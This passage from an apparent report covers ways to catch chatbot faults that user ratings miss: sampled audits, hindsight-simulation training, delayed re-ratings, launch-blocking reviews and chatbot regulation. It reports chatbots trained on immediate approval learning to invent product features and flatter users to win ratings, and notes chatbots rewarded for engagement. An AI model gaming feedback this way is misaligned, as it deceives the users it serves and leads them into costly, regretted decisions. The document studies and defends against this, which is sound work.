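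### Auditing conversations that nobody rated

Weighting ratings can't reveal what silent users think, but a random sample of all conversations includes theirs. The main cost is reading time, because serious faults are rare. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of finding at least one among *n* is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting users' beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read about 3,900 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. At five minutes each, that would take about 330 hours.

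An AI grader can reduce the work if people also check what it passes. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 100,000 conversations. Staff read 200 of the flagged ones and find that half are faulty, which suggests about 500 faults among the 1,000. They also read 2,000 of the unflagged ones and find two faults, which suggests about 100 more among the other 99,000. The second estimate is very uncertain (anything from about 10 to 360 is plausible), but without it the company would be assuming that the grader misses nothing.

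Sharma and colleagues published an example of this kind of sampling in their work on Claude, but they did it as research, not as a condition for releasing a model. Routine audits before each release are still mostly a proposal. They require staff to read private conversations, and a transcript seldom shows what happened after the user closed the window.

### Rating advice after seeing the consequences

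Delayed judgement is meant to give evaluators information they otherwise lack about an answer's consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a language model simulates those consequences and the evaluator learns them before scoring the answer.

Someone who rates shopping advice on the spot has to predict whether the purchase will suit her, and the advice influences her prediction. Let *y* be the chatbot's answer, *a*(*y*) what she decides to do after reading it, *s* the facts about the product, and *U* how well things turn out for her. Her immediate rating reflects

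E[*U*(*s*, *a*(*y*))], with *s* drawn from her beliefs after reading *y*.

Hindsight simulation uses the same formula but draws *s* from a simulator that isn't given the chatbot's answer. The answer can still change what she buys, but changing her beliefs about the product no longer raises the answer's score.

For example, a shopper needs a television with an 8K screen, and the one on offer doesn't have it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot falsely confirms the feature and she is 90% sure that it's right, she expects the purchase to be worth

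0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

The customer buys nothing if she gets an honest answer, so immediate feedback rewards the lie. A simulator that gives the television only a 10% chance of having the feature assigns the purchase a value of −0.8, so the honest answer scores higher.

Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even with an imperfect simulator, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to cause them. But the chatbot can still benefit from mistakes the simulator already makes. If the simulator gave the television a 60% chance of having an 8K screen, it would value the purchase at 0.2, and lying would again receive the higher reward. The researchers also tried using the chatbot's own model as the simulator, which makes this a particular concern because the two are likely to share misconceptions.

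They tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about university courses. In each setting, the chatbot had a table of facts about three options, and the user had to ask for those facts. A 70-billion-parameter language model played the users, simulated the outcomes and picked the better of two conversations. This produced 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The simulated user was shown only part of the outcome in some runs and all of it in others.

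Training the shopping chatbot on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but pushed the real benefit to users below zero. The model had learned to describe features that products didn't have. Training with hindsight raised both measures and narrowed the gap between them.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Each person was given a requirement for the product, such as an 8K screen. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

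| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The real benefit of a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8. The immediate ratings were nearly identical, with the worse chatbot rated slightly higher. An A/B test on those ratings would have given a company no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

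These results probably overstate what the method could do for a general chatbot. The experiment could reveal within minutes whether a television had an 8K screen. But if a man asked whether to move in with his girlfriend, the simulator would have to generate a fictional version of the next few years, and the chatbot would learn to give advice that works out well in that fiction. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated, multi-stage situations will need a more adaptive simulation.

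The study with people also lacked a comparison chatbot with neither kind of feedback training, so it can't show how much of the gap came from immediate feedback making the chatbot worse and how much from hindsight making it better. Existing tests give some indication. On questions that check for invented facts, the original model scored 0.44 on average, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.43, and the one trained with hindsight 0.50, so most of the gap on these questions came from hindsight improving the model. Liang and colleagues published the work at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, but the models they trained had only seven or eight billion parameters.

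### Using real outcomes

Training on forecasts is one way to avoid simulated consequences. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to forecast events that have already happened, hides everything published after the forecast date, and rewards the model according to the actual outcome. A language model may help determine that outcome, using evidence that the forecaster couldn't have had. This works for questions whose answers eventually become public, such as whether a firm will meet its sales target, but not for whether a woman should have forgiven her sister, which has no public answer.

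A company can also ask real users to rate a conversation again later. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tested a browser extension that asks people to rate conversations on subjects such as travel, shopping and homework. It then checks for a later email on the same subject. If more than half of the distinct words across the email and the conversation appear in both, it shows the user the old conversation and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

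Eight people used the extension for two weeks. Of the 182 conversations it recorded, 71 received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust changed in 40 of these, falling in 32. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had described a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence, and one of them pointed out that the policy no longer existed.

The fall in trust had a p-value of 0.045, but the researchers tested five aspects of the ratings. If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, yet the p-value was 0.068, which suggests that the test compared participants rather than conversations and so had very little data. Asking people whether they would change a rating may also encourage them to change it, and one participant said the repeated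 surveys had made her more critical of flattering replies. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call the findings exploratory and didn't train a model on the second ratings.

In the study, researchers paid participants $40 to $100, but most conversations still got no second rating. The extension missed conversations on phones. It kept browsing history on the user's computer and asked permission each time before sharing the relevant part. This protects privacy better than a permanent record but leaves more gaps in the data.

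Sparse data of this kind are hard to train on. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising chatbots for well-being, describes this as a credit assignment problem. If someone feels lonelier after three months and 400 conversations, the developer can't tell which answers contributed, so training tends to follow whatever signal arrives quickly and often. Delayed judgements may therefore be more useful for choosing between two versions of a chatbot than for training either.

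Even then, the company has to assign the versions at random. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) illustrates this with the month-long study in which heavy chatbot users had worse outcomes. Researchers assigned the kinds of chatbot and conversation, which had no significant effect in the updated results, but they did not assign how much people used the chatbot.

### Who can stop a release

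These measurements protect users only if a bad result can delay a launch. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 GPT‑4o update says that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while tests for faults such as invented facts and deception mainly tracked progress. OpenAI later promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, but that promise does not address who makes the decision.

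One proposal is to have someone whose pay and targets don't depend on the launch decide whether to release a system. This creates a bias toward refusing, because people will blame the reviewer for a harmful release but seldom for delaying a useful one. A company could reduce this bias by requiring a written reason for each refusal and setting a date to reconsider it.

Deciding how much weight to give testers' doubts is harder. If each of 20 testers independently objects to 5% of good models, a rule that lets any one of them stop a launch will hold up 64% of good models. Requiring three objections lowers that to about 8%, but a real problem may be missed if only one tester notices it. A single objection could instead trigger an extra audit of a few days, which costs much less than cancelling the launch.

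Another safeguard is to keep at least one measure out of training. Meta did something close to this with its second reward model and separate evaluation prompts. But a measure also becomes less reliable when a company uses it to pick the best of many candidates, because part of the winner's score is luck, as with private testing on Chatbot Arena. The measure works better as a pass-or-fail check on a version the company has already chosen by other means.

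A log of changes to the reward, recording each new signal or weight, who approved it, and what result would show that it was a mistake, would help a company find the cause of a fault. Some faults appear only when changes are combined, as may have happened with GPT‑4o. Testing every combination of five changes takes 32 training runs, but a company could train just six versions, one with all the changes and five that each leave out one. Six runs are still expensive and won't fully separate changes that cause a fault only in pairs, but they show which change to remove first.

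Employees also need a way to report faults without going through the manager whose launch the report might delay. A company could name a recipient outside the product team, promise a reply by a fixed date and forbid retaliation. This is also a proposal, and even with these protections, staff who own shares in the company may stay silent about a fault that keeps users coming back.

### What the law requires

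Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime.

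Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

The duty on feedback loops fits a hiring tool that learns from its own past selections better than a chatbot that learns to flatter. Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act. Courts may have to decide whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it every few months and releases the result as a new version. A developer that updated a hiring tool every five hours, as Cursor updates Composer, would have a much weaker case for exemption.

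California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for dealing with conversations about suicide. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue. The law regulates conversations but not the reward used to train the chatbot, so a company could send every reminder on time and still train its chatbot to make people ignore them.

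China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, directly target emotional dependence. According to Xinhua (2026), platforms must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis and limit excessive use. Companies must also carry out safety assessments and give minors and elderly people extra protection (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Article 19 requires a convenient way to leave the service (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*). A company that rewarded its model mainly for keeping conversations going would be training it to work against these duties.

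An earlier draft would also have required companies to get each user's separate consent before training on their interactions. Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged the rules on training data to be the draft's most burdensome operating requirements. Separate consent gives people more control, but it could make feedback less representative, because the users who agree may be those who like the chatbot most. Xinhua describes the final rules as giving users full control over their personal data.

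The Chinese rules cover only services that provide continuing emotional interaction, so they exclude most customer-service bots. California's law likewise exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service or its own operations.

### One assistant, from the rating button to the release

Suppose a home insurer's employees use an AI assistant to answer questions about policies and draft letters to customers. The three laws probably wouldn't regulate this use, so the insurer and the developer would decide which safeguards to adopt. The EU's high-risk rules could apply, however, if the insurer also used the assistant to evaluate staff.

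Each answer has a thumbs-down button below it with two reasons, "wrong" and "not what I needed", to separate errors from correct answers that the employee didn't want. The insurer explains on the screen who will see the rating, and it doesn't rank teams by how much they use the assistant.

Employees rate about 300 of the 20,000 answers they receive each week. The developer gives these ratings a small weight in training and counts a thumbs-up only if the answer agrees with the insurer's current rules. For each version, claims specialists check a random sample of 400 unrated answers. Two weeks later, the developer shows a separate random group of employees their original questions and answers and asks whether the answers turned out to be useful. The developer does not train on the results of either check.

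A new version then produces these results:

| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among rated answers | 78% | 84% |
| Correct answers in the random audit | 91% | 88% |
| Still useful after two weeks (150 replies per version) | 74% | 70% |

The product manager wants to launch because approval has risen by six points. The other two measures have fallen, but either fall could be due to chance. The three-point fall in the audit has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the four-point fall in later ratings has a standard error of about 5 points.

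The reviewer, who doesn't report to the product manager, extends the audit to 2,000 answers per version. At three minutes each, the extra 3,200 answers take 160 hours. The larger sample reduces the standard error of the difference to about one point. If the difference is still three points, chance is an unlikely explanation, and she blocks the release. According to the log, the update combined a higher weight on approval with a new memory feature. The developer retrains the model twice, leaving out one change each time, to see which one lowered accuracy.

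Suppose that everyone at the insurer reads a clause about water damage too narrowly. Employees approve of answers that match their reading, and the specialists mark the same answers as correct. Two weeks later the letters have gone out and nobody has complained, so employees still think the answers were useful. Customers whose valid claims were refused can't rate the answers. A few may appeal, and the developer could learn from those appeals if the insurer passed them on, but most will probably assume that a clear, confident refusal is right.
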